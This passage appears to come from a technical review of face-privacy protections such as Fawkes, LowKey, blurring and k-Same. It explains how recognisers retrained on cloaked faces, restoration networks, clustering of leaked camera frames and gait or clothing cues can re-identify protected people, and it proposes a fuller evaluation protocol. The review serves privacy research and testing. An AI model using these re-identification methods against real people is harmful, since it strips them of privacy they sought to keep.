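Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) make a more basic objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, which is that the company chooses its recogniser after Ana has cloaked and posted her photograph. She can't change the cloak once somebody has scraped the picture, but the company can try a new recogniser every year. Her cloak must therefore defeat every future recogniser for as long as her face stays much the same.

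They tested two ways for the company to defeat cloaking, using the FaceScrub photographs. In the first, the company runs the cloaking tool on public faces and trains its recogniser to give cloaked and clear pictures of the same person similar embeddings, much as FaceLinkGen does. Before this training, the recogniser misidentified 55% to 77% of the clear test pictures of cloak users, depending on the cloak, compared with 8% for other people. Afterwards, cloak users were no harder to recognise than anyone else.

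The attacker's other option is to wait for a newer recogniser. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and its original version failed against MagFace, a recogniser published in March 2021. An updated Fawkes, released in April 2021, completely defeated the recogniser it targeted but also failed against MagFace. LowKey's cloak defeated MagFace but failed against a recogniser that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI had released in the same month as LowKey. Neither MagFace nor the CLIP-based recogniser had been trained on cloaked faces.

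Updating the cloak doesn't protect older photographs. The new cloak had caused the recogniser to fail every time. But when half of a person's pictures had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, the recogniser was wrong in only 6% of cases, because it could match the camera's picture to the older half.

One uncloaked photograph can have the same effect. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that a company with many uncloaked photographs of a user could defeat Fawkes. But they reported over 80% protection when half of the user's photographs were uncloaked, provided the user also posted specially made pictures under a second identity. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked photograph greatly weakened the cloaks. The choice of recogniser probably explains much of the difference. A classifier trained on all of Ana's photographs can be misled if most of them are cloaked,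 whereas a nearest-match search needs only one uncloaked photograph.

The experiments used neatly aligned faces and one cloak user at a time, which may have made the company's task easier, although counting only the top match made it harder. A company might hesitate to adopt a more robust recogniser if it were less accurate on everybody else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem by running the robust recogniser only when the ordinary one's best match was weak, so fewer than 2% of clear pictures went through both.

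### What the designers say

The Fawkes team did not expect any one cloak to keep working indefinitely. In Capetowner's *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (2020), Emily Wenger, one of the designers of Fawkes, called the contest with facial recognition a cat-and-mouse game and said that people needed both technical tools and laws, since "there will always be illegal actors".

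In January 2021, Janssen and Carton (2021) found that none of Fawkes's protection levels worked in their test on Azure. Wenger's team also noticed that Azure had started to recognise people despite their cloaks, but didn't know why. According to *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, the team then released an update that worked against Azure again. Wenger told the reporter that regulation would always leave a gap between the law and what people want, and UChicago CS, her university department, quotes her as saying that tools like Fawkes fill that gap.

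This reply doesn't address the critics' objection, because an updated cloak can protect new photographs against today's services but not photographs that a company has already scraped. For this reason, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues deny that there is an arms race. Cloaks make most sense for somebody with no earlier photographs online who would value even a year or two of protection. Anyone who posts pictures only because of the cloak may end up worse off than if they had posted none.

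The designers later accepted most of the criticism. Wenger, Shan and colleagues conclude in *SoK*, their review of tools against face recognition, that none gives lasting protection against recognisers that keep improving, and that a company needs to break a cloak only once. They suggest moving the defence to the websites that host the photographs, which could limit scraping and coordinate the cloaks of many users, including on pictures that their friends post. A later revision of *Ulixes* (2020), another cloaking system, also cites the criticism and concludes that cloaks should not depend on corrupting a company's data.

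*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent cloak that needs only one photograph of the user. It uses Arc2Face to generate more images of the same person, then computes a single mask that the user can add to every picture. In one set of tests on six standard recognisers, the mask prevented a correct top match in 85% to 88% of cases on average, but those tests were naive. Reusing the mask also creates a new weakness, because anyone who obtains one photograph both with and without it could subtract one version from the other and remove roughly the same pattern from the user's other pictures.

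## How much leaked or labelled data does the attacker need?

An attacker who can run the protection tool may need only one named photograph of each target, along with a few thousand protected pictures of strangers. An attacker who has nothing but a leaked folder of protected pictures needs names on at least some pictures of every target. Claims that an attack "needs little data" are hard to compare because they can refer to any of four quantities:

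- the number of named pictures of each target;
- the number of people the names cover;
- the share of protected pictures in the training set;
- the number of pairs, each a clear picture and its protected version, made from strangers' faces.

| Attack | Named pictures of each target | Protected pictures for training |
|---|---|---|
| Naive recognition | One or more, clear | None |
| Parrot classifier | Several, protected | The targets' own |
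| Recogniser retrained on protected faces | Several, protected | Strangers' pictures, sorted by person |
| Reversal | One or more, clear | Pairs from strangers |
| FaceLinkGen on photographs | One or more, clear | Pairs from strangers, two for each person |

These attacks can name only people whose names are in the attacker's data. An attacker who only wants to link pictures of the same person needs no names.

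### A leak with names on one picture in ten

Suppose somebody leaks 3,000 protected frames from the office lobby camera, 50 of each of the 60 staff, and only 300 are labelled with names. What an attacker can do with the leak depends on which staff appear in the labelled frames.

If the 300 named frames are spread evenly across the staff, the attacker has five of each person and can train a classifier for all 60. If they all show the same six people, the classifier has 50 examples of each and may recognise those six very well, but it can never identify Ana if she is one of the other 54. Its accuracy on new frames spread evenly across the staff would be at most 10%.

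Names might also be assigned to frames at random, with each frame having a one-in-ten chance of carrying one. Somebody with 50 frames would then have a 0.5% chance of having no named frame, compared with 59% for somebody with five. A leak with few names therefore mostly exposes the people who appear often.

The names in the leak matter much less if the attacker can also run the camera's software, because the attacker can then run the staff photographs through it to get protected examples of everyone.

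### Do more pictures of the same person help?

*Faceless Person Recognition: Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh et al., 2016) varied the number of named pictures per person. It used Flickr photo albums of people in many poses, with the heads blurred or blacked out. The study used seventeen image networks to extract features from the head, body and scene, and trained a simple classifier for each person on the pictures tagged with that person's name. It also retrained the networks on pictures with heads hidden in the same way.

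In one test, the tagged and untagged pictures mostly came from the same events, and in the other they came from different days. The table shows the percentage of people the program named correctly.

| Tagged pictures per person, on average | Same event, blurred | Same event, blacked out | Other days, blurred | Other days, blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 63.1 | 57.3 | 22.2 | 11.4 |
| 2.5 | 71.8 | 65.0 | 24.3 | 12.2 |
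| 5 | 78.0 | 70.9 | 24.5 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 80.9 | 28.8 | 14.7 |
| Always naming the most common person | 1.04 | 1.04 | 4.65 | 4.65 |

With eight times as many tags, accuracy at recognising people whose heads were blacked out rose by almost 24 percentage points when the photos came from the same event, but by only three when they came from different days. For example, more tagged photos of Ana in a red coat help to find her in other pictures from the same party, but they help much less a month later, when she is wearing something else.

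The source of the tags can matter more than their number. With about one tag per person from the same event, the program identified 57.3% of people whose heads were blacked out. With ten tags per person from other days, it identified only 47.4%, even though heads were visible and it had only 65 people to choose from, compared with 366 in the same-event test. Oh and colleagues conclude that people protect themselves better by avoiding being tagged at an event than by blacking out their heads in every picture of it.

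Extra clear pictures may not help a recogniser that was never trained on protected ones. *Ulixes* describes a test in which seven identification methods had 2 to 15 clear pictures of each person. They still failed on cloaked pictures because the network that computed the embeddings had trained only on clear faces.

An attacker with labelled data for more people can identify more of them, but the classifier is also more likely to confuse them. When Hanisch and colleagues reduced the number of people in their tests from 1,000 to as few as three, accuracy rose for every face protection. Even k-Same-Pixel, the most resistant method, allowed about 60% accuracy with three randomly chosen people, compared with 33% for guessing.

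### What pictures without names can add

An attacker could still use the 2,700 unnamed frames in the lobby leak by computing an embedding for each frame and grouping similar ones into clusters. If a cluster contains only Ana's frames, linking one of them to her name identifies her in all the others.

Real clusters contain mistakes. Suppose one has 42 frames of Ana and eight of Carla, and the attacker has names for five of them, four of Ana and one of Carla. Giving the whole cluster its most common name labels the other 45 frames, 38 of them correctly. But if the attacker had a name for only one frame, there would be a 16% chance that the frame was of Carla, in which case every frame of Ana would get the wrong name.

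The attacker can also use pseudo-labels, which are names that a model assigns to unlabelled pictures. *Semi-Leak* (2022), a study of privacy risks in partly labelled training, describes the usual method. A model predicts a label for each unlabelled picture, keeps the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and trains on those pictures together with the labelled ones. This can add many examples with little effort, but it also adds any wrong labels that the model predicted with high confidence.

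Researchers have used both techniques to improve ordinary recognition. *Going Deeper into Semi-supervised Person Re-identification* (2021) describes clustering pictures of people by the appearance of separate body parts, then retraining on the named and pseudo-labelled pictures together. *Improving Face Recognition by Clustering Unlabeled Faces in the Wild* (2020) reports gains from clustering clear faces and giving less weight in training to those that may be in the wrong cluster. It also warns that earlier methods assumed nobody appears in both the labelled and unlabelled sets. In a leak, most people would appear in both, so a program that made this assumption would treat Ana's unnamed frames as a new person and learn to separate them from her named ones.

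Clustering protected faces should work best when a tool changes each person's face consistently. For example, an ordinary recogniser could match most pairs of PerceptFace pictures. If a system chooses a new substitute face for every frame, the clusters are more likely to form around the substitutes.

Direct tests of partly labelled attacks on protected faces seem to be rare. The closest is another experiment by Oh and colleagues, whose system Hao and colleagues describe as semi-supervised. Instead of naming each picture separately, the program chose the names *Y* for all the untagged pictures together, to make this quantity as large as possible:

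$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\phi(Y_i\mid X_i)+\frac{\alpha}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\mathbf 1[Y_i=Y_j]\,\psi(X_i,X_j)$$

Here *V* is the set of pictures and *E* is the set of pairs of pictures that the program compares. The first term is large when each name *Y<sub>i</sub>* fits picture *X<sub>i</sub>*. The second term counts *ψ*, the estimated probability that two pictures show the same person, only when both pictures receive the same name. The weight *α* was 100.

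The next table gives results for 199 people, with about ten tagged pictures of each person, taken on other days. An attacker who always guessed the most common person would be right 1.97% of the time.

| Heads | Each picture on its own (%) | Untagged pictures considered together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All visible | 45.8 | 51.1 |
| Only the head in question blurred | 30.7 | 41.4 |
| All blurred | 30.7 | 36.0 |
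| Only the head in question blacked out | 19.6 | 35.0 |
| All blacked out | 19.6 | 23.9 |

Unnamed pictures helped most when the person's head was visible in some of them. The program could recognise Ana in those and pass her name on to the picture with the hidden head, perhaps because she wore the same coat in both. When every head was blacked out, the program had much less information to pass on.

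Better clustering would not have solved that problem. In a preliminary test on 65 people, the researchers gave the program the correct grouping of each album's pictures by person. This raised accuracy from 39.2% to 53.8% when one head was blacked out, but only from 17.8% to 19.9% when all heads were. The tagged pictures came from other days, so the program still had to recognise the person in each group to name it. Name tags on some pictures in the same albums would have removed that step and might have helped much more.

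False links can greatly reduce accuracy. The program compared only pictures in the same album and ignored pairs with a match probability below 0.5. When it also used these weaker matches, accuracy on visible heads at the same event fell from 91.8% to 67.3%.

### Recognition from cues outside the face

In the main same-event test, the program still identified 71.3% of 581 people with every head blacked out. With no facial detail available, it must have recognised them from their bodies, clothes and surroundings.

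These results date from 2016, and the system used AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Later research on person re-identification, which matches pictures of a whole person taken at different times or by different cameras, also found that faces can matter little. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) found that blurring faces reduced accuracy only marginally. In a further comparison, a whole-body model outperformed the face-recognition model ArcFace, and adding ArcFace to the body model made the results slightly worse. The pictures resembled surveillance footage and often showed partly covered faces, which put ArcFace at a disadvantage.

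Changing clothes protects people less than it did in 2016. *DIFFER* (2025) trains a system to separate a person's identity from their clothing. When people had changed clothes, its first match was right 68.5% of the time on one standard dataset and 58.2% on another, although visible faces may have contributed to these scores. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026) lists other systems that rely on gait, body shape or skeletal movement.

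Gait alone can be enough to identify someone in good conditions. Hanisch and colleagues tested recognisers on motion-capture recordings of 57 people walking. The recordings contained only the positions of 52 points on the body, and the recognisers identified the right person 80% to 98% of the time. An ordinary camera would record those positions less precisely, but replacing Ana's face would not change how she walks.

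In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) located 562,626 faces in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, so they could blur or cover them. They acknowledge that hiding faces gives no formal guarantee of privacy, since people and machines may still identify somebody from cues such as height and clothing.

### How much of the training set has to be protected?

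Hanisch and colleagues found that protecting a quarter of the training pictures often works as well as protecting all of them. Every picture in their tests was labelled with a name, so they did not test the effect of labelling only some of the pictures.

The experiment shows that clear pictures can replace many of the protected ones in training, but not that a small leak is enough. The recogniser trained on 9,000 people with 8 to 20 pictures each, so even a quarter of that set came to at least 18,000 protected pictures. The total number of pictures also stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do with fewer overall.

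Clear data was a poorer replacement for protected data in the gait tests. For most ways of disguising a walk, recognisers did best when all the training recordings were protected. The exceptions were two disguises that added random noise to the positions, for which recognisers did best with 25% of the recordings protected and worst with 100%. One reason clear data was generally a poorer replacement may be that the gait recognisers trained only on the 57 people under attack, without a large background set.

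A collection can also be left partly unprotected by accident. Yang and colleagues used Amazon's face detector to find faces in ImageNet, then paid people to correct the results. They checked 500 pictures from the ten categories with the most faces. The detector had missed 43 faces, and 19 were still missing after the corrections. One missed face in a photo album could give an attacker the visible head that helped so much in Oh and colleagues' experiment.

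### How many pairs of strangers does the attacker need?

Todt and colleagues trained each of their restoration networks on roughly 123,000 pairs, from 4,500 people with an average of 27 pictures each, and did not test smaller sets. Guo and colleagues tested smaller sets, partly because the PerceptFace paper had suggested limiting how many pictures each user can protect.

For the photo tools, FaceLinkGen was trained on two pictures each of 32 to 1,024 people, which gives 64 to 2,048 pairs of original and protected pictures. For face-recognition templates, it was trained on 256 to 8,192 people, because a company that runs a recognition service can usually obtain more examples than an outsider. The attack can work with so few pairs because it starts from a recogniser that can already tell people apart, so it only has to learn how the protection changes a face.

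The attack on PartialFace succeeded with few training examples. Against MinusFace, the success rate levelled off once the training data covered around 2,048 people, or 4,096 pairs. A limit of 100 pictures a day would delay an attacker with one account by about six weeks. That might discourage someone who is only curious, but it would not protect a template that a bank keeps for years.

The evidence that a small training set is enough is weaker for WDP, the most resistant of the photo tools. FaceLinkGen reached a success rate of 0.40, averaged over searches with one picture protected and searches with both protected. An ordinary recogniser with no extra training scores 0.344 on that measure, because it often finds the match when both pictures are protected. In the main experiment, which also used 1,024 people but adjusted the network in larger steps, FaceLinkGen averaged 0.552. How the attacker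 trains the network can evidently matter as much as the number of pairs.

With limited data, a restoration network did worse than FaceLinkGen, even though Guo and colleagues had first trained it on clear faces to make the comparison fair. It scored close to zero on WDP, and on MinusFace it needed more examples than FaceLinkGen. As in the main experiment, it did better than FaceLinkGen only on TIP-IM.

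### When the training data don't match the target

An attacker may have plenty of protected pictures, but made with a different tool or settings from those used on the pictures they want to match. Hao and colleagues' verification test measures how well training on such pictures carries over. The table gives VGG19's score before the slash and ResNet50's after it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect matching.

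| Protection under test | Trained on clear faces only | Also trained on other protections | Also trained on the same protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, 35-pixel window | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.96 |
| Pixelation, 15-pixel blocks | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.76 / 0.66 | 0.89 / 0.92 |
| P3, threshold 10 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.95 |
| Scrambling | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.95 / 0.97 |

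Training on blurred faces helped the networks slightly with pixelated ones. The gain was too small to pick one celebrity out of 530, and the networks named fewer than 1% of them from 15-pixel blocks, but it could help somebody who already suspects who is in the picture. Training on blur and pixelation did not help the networks with P3 or scrambling, which alter the frequency patterns in a JPEG.

Even training on faces protected by the same method may not help an attacker if those faces retain little identifying information. For example, k-same-net generates a synthetic face for each group of similar people. VGG19 identified 9.1% of the celebrities protected this way when it trained only on clear faces, and 9.5% when its training data also included faces protected by k-same-net.

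Todt and colleagues ran a similar test on restoration. They blurred the target faces with a 29-pixel window and trained separate networks on windows of 21, 25, 29, 33 and 37 pixels. They also trained networks on pixelation, random noise and DP Snow, which turns pixels grey. The matching blur gave the best results, and accuracy fell as the training pictures differed more from the target. An attacker who doesn't know the exact blur could start with a rough estimate, but training on a different type of protection worked much worse.

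An attacker with access to the protection tool may not need any real faces to learn how to undo the protection. Todt and colleagues also trained their networks on about 126,000 pictures of computer-generated people from DigiFace-1M, then tested them on real celebrities from CelebA. The networks still worked well for most of the 15 protections. To identify someone, the attacker would also need a photograph of each person to search for.

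## Why do tests of the same system disagree?

A test's score depends on the attacker, the people in the test and the scoring rule, as well as on the protection. McPherson and colleagues pixelated faces 224 pixels wide to a grid of about 14 by 14 blocks, and their network correctly identified 57.56% of them from among 530 celebrities. In *FairDeFace*, Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues pixelated faces about as coarsely, but their attack identified only about 1% of them from among 600 or 800 people.

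Both attackers trained on pixelated faces, but McPherson and colleagues trained a whole network on about 115 pictures per person. The *FairDeFace* attacker trained only a classifier on top of ArcFace's unchanged embeddings, with 14 to 20 pictures per person, some of poor quality. The higher score is the better guide to how much identity this pixelation leaves in a good photograph, because another attack may succeed where one has failed.

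### A badly trained attacker makes protection look strong

The MinusFace and PartialFace papers reported that a U-Net, a common type of restoration network, could not recover faces from their protected templates. Guo and colleagues repeated the attack with two training recipes. The older one used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a basic method of adjusting a network's weights. The newer one used AdamW, which adapts the size of the adjustment for each weight. It also added instance normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard average and spread for each image.

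The table gives the percentage of restored faces that two commercial services accepted as the same person.

| Training recipe | MinusFace, Face++ | MinusFace, Amazon | PartialFace, Face++ | PartialFace, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, no normalisation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| AdamW and instance normalisation | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

With normalisation and SGD, the network produced the structure of a face, but the details were hard to recognise. Guo and colleagues conclude that the earlier networks had not finished learning. Their own SGD version did somewhat worse than the original attacks, producing almost uniform pictures where the earlier papers showed blurry faces. However, both failed to restore the faces, and the templates were not the cause.

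A simple control would catch this kind of failure. The tester runs the same attack on a protection it should defeat, such as a light blur. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the new system is not evidence of privacy.

Results also depend on the kind of attack, even when the attack is well trained. In *A Framework for Evaluating Image Obfuscation under Deep Learning-Assisted Privacy Attacks*, Tekli, Al Bouna and colleagues blurred pictures of 854 celebrities and attacked them in two ways. Restoring the faces and then recognising them identified 135 people, while a classifier trained directly on blurred faces identified 692.

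Many studies never try the stronger attacks. Hanisch and colleagues surveyed 49 papers on disguising faces, voices, gait and other personal traits. In 41 of them, the recogniser had not trained on any protected data, and 37 used a single recogniser. Only one paper considered whether an attacker could reverse the protection, and only in theory.

### The recogniser, the crop and the threshold

No single recogniser is the most dangerous for every protection. The Eigenfaces result on blur is one example, and Hanisch and colleagues found another in their gait tests. The method that did best on undisguised walking used every recorded position of the body, but a method that first summarised those positions did much better on recordings with added noise. Hanisch and colleagues recommend testing with recognisers that work in different ways. Rosberg and colleagues say that when an attack targets ArcFace,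 scoring the result only with ArcFace makes little sense.

*FairDeFace* shows how much one system's score can vary within a single study. The table gives the percentage of protected faces that escaped recognition. DeepPrivacy2 is a successor to DeepPrivacy that generates sharper faces. BFW and DemogPairs are sets of photographs with equal numbers of people from each of several demographic groups.

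| Test | DeepPrivacy2 | CIAGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Verification with ArcFace, BFW | 83.0 | 46.0 |
| Verification with ArcFace, DemogPairs | 71.1 | 48.9 |
| Verification with Face++, BFW | 97.2 | 82.7 |
| Verification with Face++, DemogPairs | 91.3 | 85.1 |
| Identification with ArcFace, average | 96 | 91 |

CIAGAN hid fewer than half of the faces in the ArcFace verification test and nine in ten in the identification test. Matching was easier in the verification test because the attacker had the original of the protected photograph, while in the identification test the attacker had other photographs and hundreds of candidates. Thresholds also differ between recognisers, and a looser threshold makes protection look weaker because it accepts more matches, both correct and false.

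A test should also show how often recognition fails on unprotected faces. In *FairDeFace*, ArcFace failed to verify about one unprotected pair in six, so a protection that hid 20% of faces in that test would have been barely better than no protection.

Preparing the faces poorly can have the same effect. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) examined how thirteen tools that aim to mislead recognisers prepare faces for testing. Only the oldest aligned them. Ten used the same four thresholds, which seven later programs repeat to six decimal places, and none of the papers explains where the values came from. Suppose two aligned photographs of Ana have a similarity of 0.5 and the threshold for a match is 0.3. If careless cropping lowers the similarity to 0.28, the recogniser fails to match them, even though no one has protected her picture.

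The face detector can cause problems even earlier. In *FairDeFace*, the RetinaFace detector found only 28% of the faces in BFW, although it found nearly all of them in the other datasets. The paper's main tests used a more reliable detector, but it found a face in only 46% of the pixelated pictures. These missed faces may have contributed to pixelation's excellent privacy score, but a real attacker could draw a box around the face by hand.

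Even the choice of measure can change which protection ranks best. Tekli and colleagues restored the same 370 faces after four kinds of protection. Motion blur protected best when they compared the pictures visually, random black pixels when they compared embeddings, and Gaussian blur when they measured a celebrity recogniser's confidence in the right name. They used an already trained network against motion blur but trained the networks for the other three protections themselves, so motion blur may have ranked best partly because the attack on it was weaker.

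### Fewer people, and people who look less alike

Identification gets easier as the list of candidates gets shorter. Suppose that each wrong candidate has a probability *q* of scoring higher than the right one, independently of the others. With *N* candidates, the top-1 accuracy is

$$a=(1-q)^{N-1}$$

The table uses *q* = 0.001, which means that the recogniser and the pictures are equally good in every row.

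| Candidates | Accuracy (%) | Chance rate (%) | Accuracy divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.8 | 0.1 | 368 |
| 100 | 90.6 | 1 | 91 |
| 10 | 99.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 33.3 | 3 |

The protection looks worst with three candidates when judged by the attack's accuracy, but worst with 1,000 when that accuracy is compared with chance. Reports need to give the accuracy, the comparison with chance, and the number of candidates.

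Real errors are not independent, because people mostly get confused with others who look like them. It therefore matters who is in the test. When Hanisch and colleagues shrank their test from 1,000 people, they drew ten random groups at each size and compared them with groups chosen by four rules:

- **Classification:** keep the people whom a recogniser identifies most accurately from protected pictures.
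- **Metadata:** keep people who differ most in recorded attributes such as age and sex.
- **Distinctive:** keep people whose own embeddings lie close together and far from everyone else's.
- **Centre:** start with the two people whose average embeddings are furthest apart, then keep adding the person furthest from the group's average.

For groups of 15 to 500 people, the classification and centre rules raised average accuracy by more than 10% over the best random group. For groups of fewer than 62 people, the metadata rule did worse than the best random groups. With three selected people, accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% against k-Same-Pixel and reached 100% against DP Samp. These figures are for the classification rule according to the study's text, but for the centre rule according to the graph's caption. In the gait tests, no rule beat the best random groups, probably because there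 were only 57 people to choose from.

These gains may be somewhat too large. Hanisch and colleagues selected the people before splitting their pictures into training and test sets, so the same pictures could influence both the selection and the score. Each person had only two to five test pictures, and some people will have qualified by luck. Selecting people on one set of pictures and scoring them on another would remove this problem. The study also set each protection so that recognition started low, so its scores can't be used to rank the protections.

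### How a test can overstate the danger

Small closed sets make an attack look more successful than it would be in an open search, and the definition of success can also inflate a result. Tekli and colleagues had five test pictures of each celebrity and counted a person as identified if the classifier named at least two of them correctly. By that rule, it identified 81% of the 854 people. Suppose it was right on half of all pictures, independently of each other. The share of people with at least two correct pictures would be

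$$1-0.5^5-5\times0.5^5=0.8125$$

So the 81% result is compatible with an accuracy of about 50% on single pictures. At that accuracy, requiring at least three correct pictures would give 50%, and requiring all five would give 3%. The rule also counts a success when the classifier gives the right name twice and the same wrong name three times, although an attacker who chose the most frequent name would be wrong.

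Near-duplicate pictures shared between the training and test sets can inflate reported accuracy, and they are harder to spot than a generous scoring rule. In *Fairly Private*, Noiret and colleagues removed repeated photographs by comparing checksums, short codes computed from each file. This catches exact copies but misses resized or recropped ones, which have different checksums. Suppose that half of the test pictures have a near-copy in the training set, and that the attacker correctly names the people in 95% of those but only 40% of the rest. The reported accuracy would be 67.5%, but accuracy on new photographs would be closer to 40%.

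Using separate datasets for training and testing doesn't necessarily keep the same people out of both. Guo and colleagues argue that it can be riskier than splitting one dataset by person, because famous people appear in many datasets under labels that are hard to match up. They also scored restored MinusFace templates against a different photograph of each person. Amazon's acceptance rate for the improved U-Net fell only from 99.8% to 96.2%, so in this case the high rate did not depend on comparing against the same photograph.

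Celebrity photographs tend to be sharp, well lit and plentiful. Tekli and colleagues trained their classifier on 55 pictures of each person, some of them collected through Google. To compare four protections, they started with 1,307 CelebA pictures and kept only the 370 that a celebrity recogniser identified correctly with at least 70% confidence. Such pictures suit a worst-case test, but few people have dozens of good portraits online.

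### One right name among eleven

Suppose an attacker searches a gallery of one million people for a protected face, and the threshold wrongly accepts one in 100,000 pairs of different people. The expected number of wrong candidates is

$$\frac{999{,}999}{100{,}000}\approx10$$

If the right person is in the gallery and passes the threshold, the list has about eleven names, and ten are wrong. Only about one search in 22,000 returns no wrong candidates. If the right person is not in the gallery, all ten or so names are wrong, and a reader can't tell this from the length of the list.

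The attacker can rank the candidates by score, but somebody comes first even when the right person is missing.

Suppose the attacker searches for 100 protected faces. Half of the people are in the gallery, and the threshold accepts the correct match for half of those. The searches return 25 right names and about 1,000 wrong ones, so about 2.4% of the candidates are right. A threshold 100 times stricter would reduce the wrong names to about ten, but it would lose some of the right ones.

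An attacker can reduce wrong matches more easily by using outside information to narrow the gallery. If the attacker knows the person's employer and can cut the gallery to 1,000 people, the original threshold produces one wrong candidate in every 100 searches. If the gallery is cut to the 60 people in the office with the lobby camera, it produces about one in every 1,700.

The calculation assumes that the false match rate is the same for everyone, but wrong candidates often share the person's sex, age and ethnicity, which makes them more convincing. Testers also need to measure the rate on protected faces, because several of the photo tools that Guo and colleagues attacked moved faces into a separate region of the embedding space, where a threshold tuned on clear faces may produce a different rate.

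### Protection can differ between demographic groups

An average score can hide weaker protection for some groups. Noiret and colleagues' program blurred or pixelated each face as heavily as it could while a face detector could still find it, but it did not protect everyone equally. The table gives the percentage of protected pictures that the attacker's classifier named correctly. The blur level is the width of the blur relative to the face.

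| Group | Median blur level | Named after blurring (%) | Named after pixelation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.133 | 37.1 | 41.6 |
| Non-white | 0.109 | 55.7 | 40.7 |
| Men | 0.132 | 43.8 | 43.9 |
| Women | 0.126 | 35.6 | 38.8 |

The detector lost non-white faces at a lower level of blur, so the program blurred them less. Noiret and colleagues suspect this is because the detector was trained mostly on white faces. With pixelation, the median level was the same for every group and the racial gap on this measure almost disappeared, which fits that explanation. By other measures, pixelation still protected non-white people less well.

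Blur level cannot explain the gap between men and women, since the program blurred women slightly less and the classifier still identified them less often. The non-white groups were small, so a few easily recognised people could have shifted the results. The tables cover only protected faces, and some of the differences may come from the recogniser rather than the protection.

*FairDeFace* used more balanced datasets. BFW has 100 people in each of eight demographic groups, and DemogPairs has 100 in each of six. When ArcFace compared protected and original faces, pixelation, Fawkes, k-Same and DeepPrivacy all protected Black men less well than some other groups. CIAGAN protected men less well than women against ArcFace, but women less well than men against Face++. All three GAN-based systems protected Asian people best against Face++. A designer therefore can't establish fairness by testing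 with one recogniser, since, as Noiret and colleagues point out, the attacker chooses which one to use.

Whether a test finds bias also depends on how it defines fairness. *FairDeFace* divides one group's protection rate by another's and reports bias if the ratio is at or below 1 − *ε*, for values of *ε* from 0.02 to 0.2. Suppose a tool hides 91% of one group and 96% of another. The ratio is 0.948, which counts as bias when *ε* is 0.05 but not when it is 0.1. The attacker identifies 9% of the first group and 4% of the second, so the first group's failure rate is more than twice the second's. If a tool hides over 90% of every group, the ratio always stays above 0.9, and a test with *ε* set to 0.1 can't report bias however unequal the failure rates are. *FairDeFace* recommends smaller values of *ε* when protection rates are high.

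Test results can differ depending on whether they count pictures the tool fails to process, which leave the people in them unprotected. Fawkes failed on 16% of pictures in the BFW dataset and 51% in DemogPairs, and CIAGAN failed on 15% of pictures overall. Both tools often failed disproportionately on Asian women and Black men. If a tool processes 85 of 100 people's pictures, hides the person's identity in 91% of those and publishes the rest unaltered, it protects about 77% of the people, but a test that leaves out the failures would report 91%.

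### A protocol for comparable results

In their survey, Wei and colleagues found no standard benchmark. For the one proposed in *How Private is Private?*, Wei and colleagues combine pictures from four collections into a demographically balanced set called UtilFace, and merge privacy, usefulness and image quality into one score. Shared pictures would remove one cause of disagreement, but with only ready-made recognisers as attackers, the results could be comparable and still all be too favourable. A fuller protocol would have these steps:

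1. Publish the tool's exact settings, and count every picture it fails to process as unprotected.
2. Train the attack's embedding or restoration network on strangers. Take each target's gallery and test pictures on different days, and remove near-copies as well as identical files.
3. Run each attack on unprotected faces and on a weak protection that it should defeat. Fix any attack that fails there.
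4. Use a ready-made recogniser, one retrained on protected faces and a restoration network. Include recognisers that the tool's designers did not use, and report the most successful attack as well as the average.
5. Repeat the test with 1,000, 100 and 10 people. At each size, use ten random groups and one group of easily distinguished people, selected from pictures outside the test. Give the chance rate and the accuracy on single pictures.
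6. Add a search in which half of the people are missing from the gallery. Report how many right people it finds and how many wrong names it returns per search, at a false match rate measured on protected faces.
7. Give the share of people identified in each demographic group, with and without protection, and a margin of error that reflects the number of people rather than the number of pictures.

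## Which guarantees limit recognition whatever the attacker trains?

Two kinds of guarantee limit every recogniser, including future ones. k-anonymity gives several people the same protected picture, so a recogniser can't use the picture to tell them apart. Differential privacy adds enough randomness that a protected picture could plausibly have come from somebody else. Both depend on conditions that ordinary photo sharing tends to break, and the systems that apply differential privacy to faces use settings too weak to guarantee much.

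### Five people, one picture

k-Same, the method that Newton and colleagues introduced, works through a set of face images as follows:

1. Pick a face and find the *k* − 1 remaining faces most similar to it.
2. Average the *k* faces.
3. Publish one copy of the average in place of each original, and remove the *k* originals from the set.
4. Repeat. If fewer than 2*k* faces remain, average them all together.

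Suppose the office with 60 staff uses *k* = 5 to protect one portrait of each person. The program publishes five copies each of 12 different pictures. Ana shares hers with Ben, Carla, Dev and Eva. A recogniser that always gives the same answer to the same picture must give all five copies the same name, so it is right about at most one of them. Across the office, it can name at most 12 of the 60 people correctly, or 20%.

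Guessing at random doesn't help. If the recogniser answers with person *i*'s name with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, its average success over the five copies is

$$\frac{p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4+p_5}{5}\le\frac15$$

because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The attacker may know the program and even the members of each group, and the limit still holds. A parrot attack gains nothing either, since its training data would contain five identical pictures with five different names.

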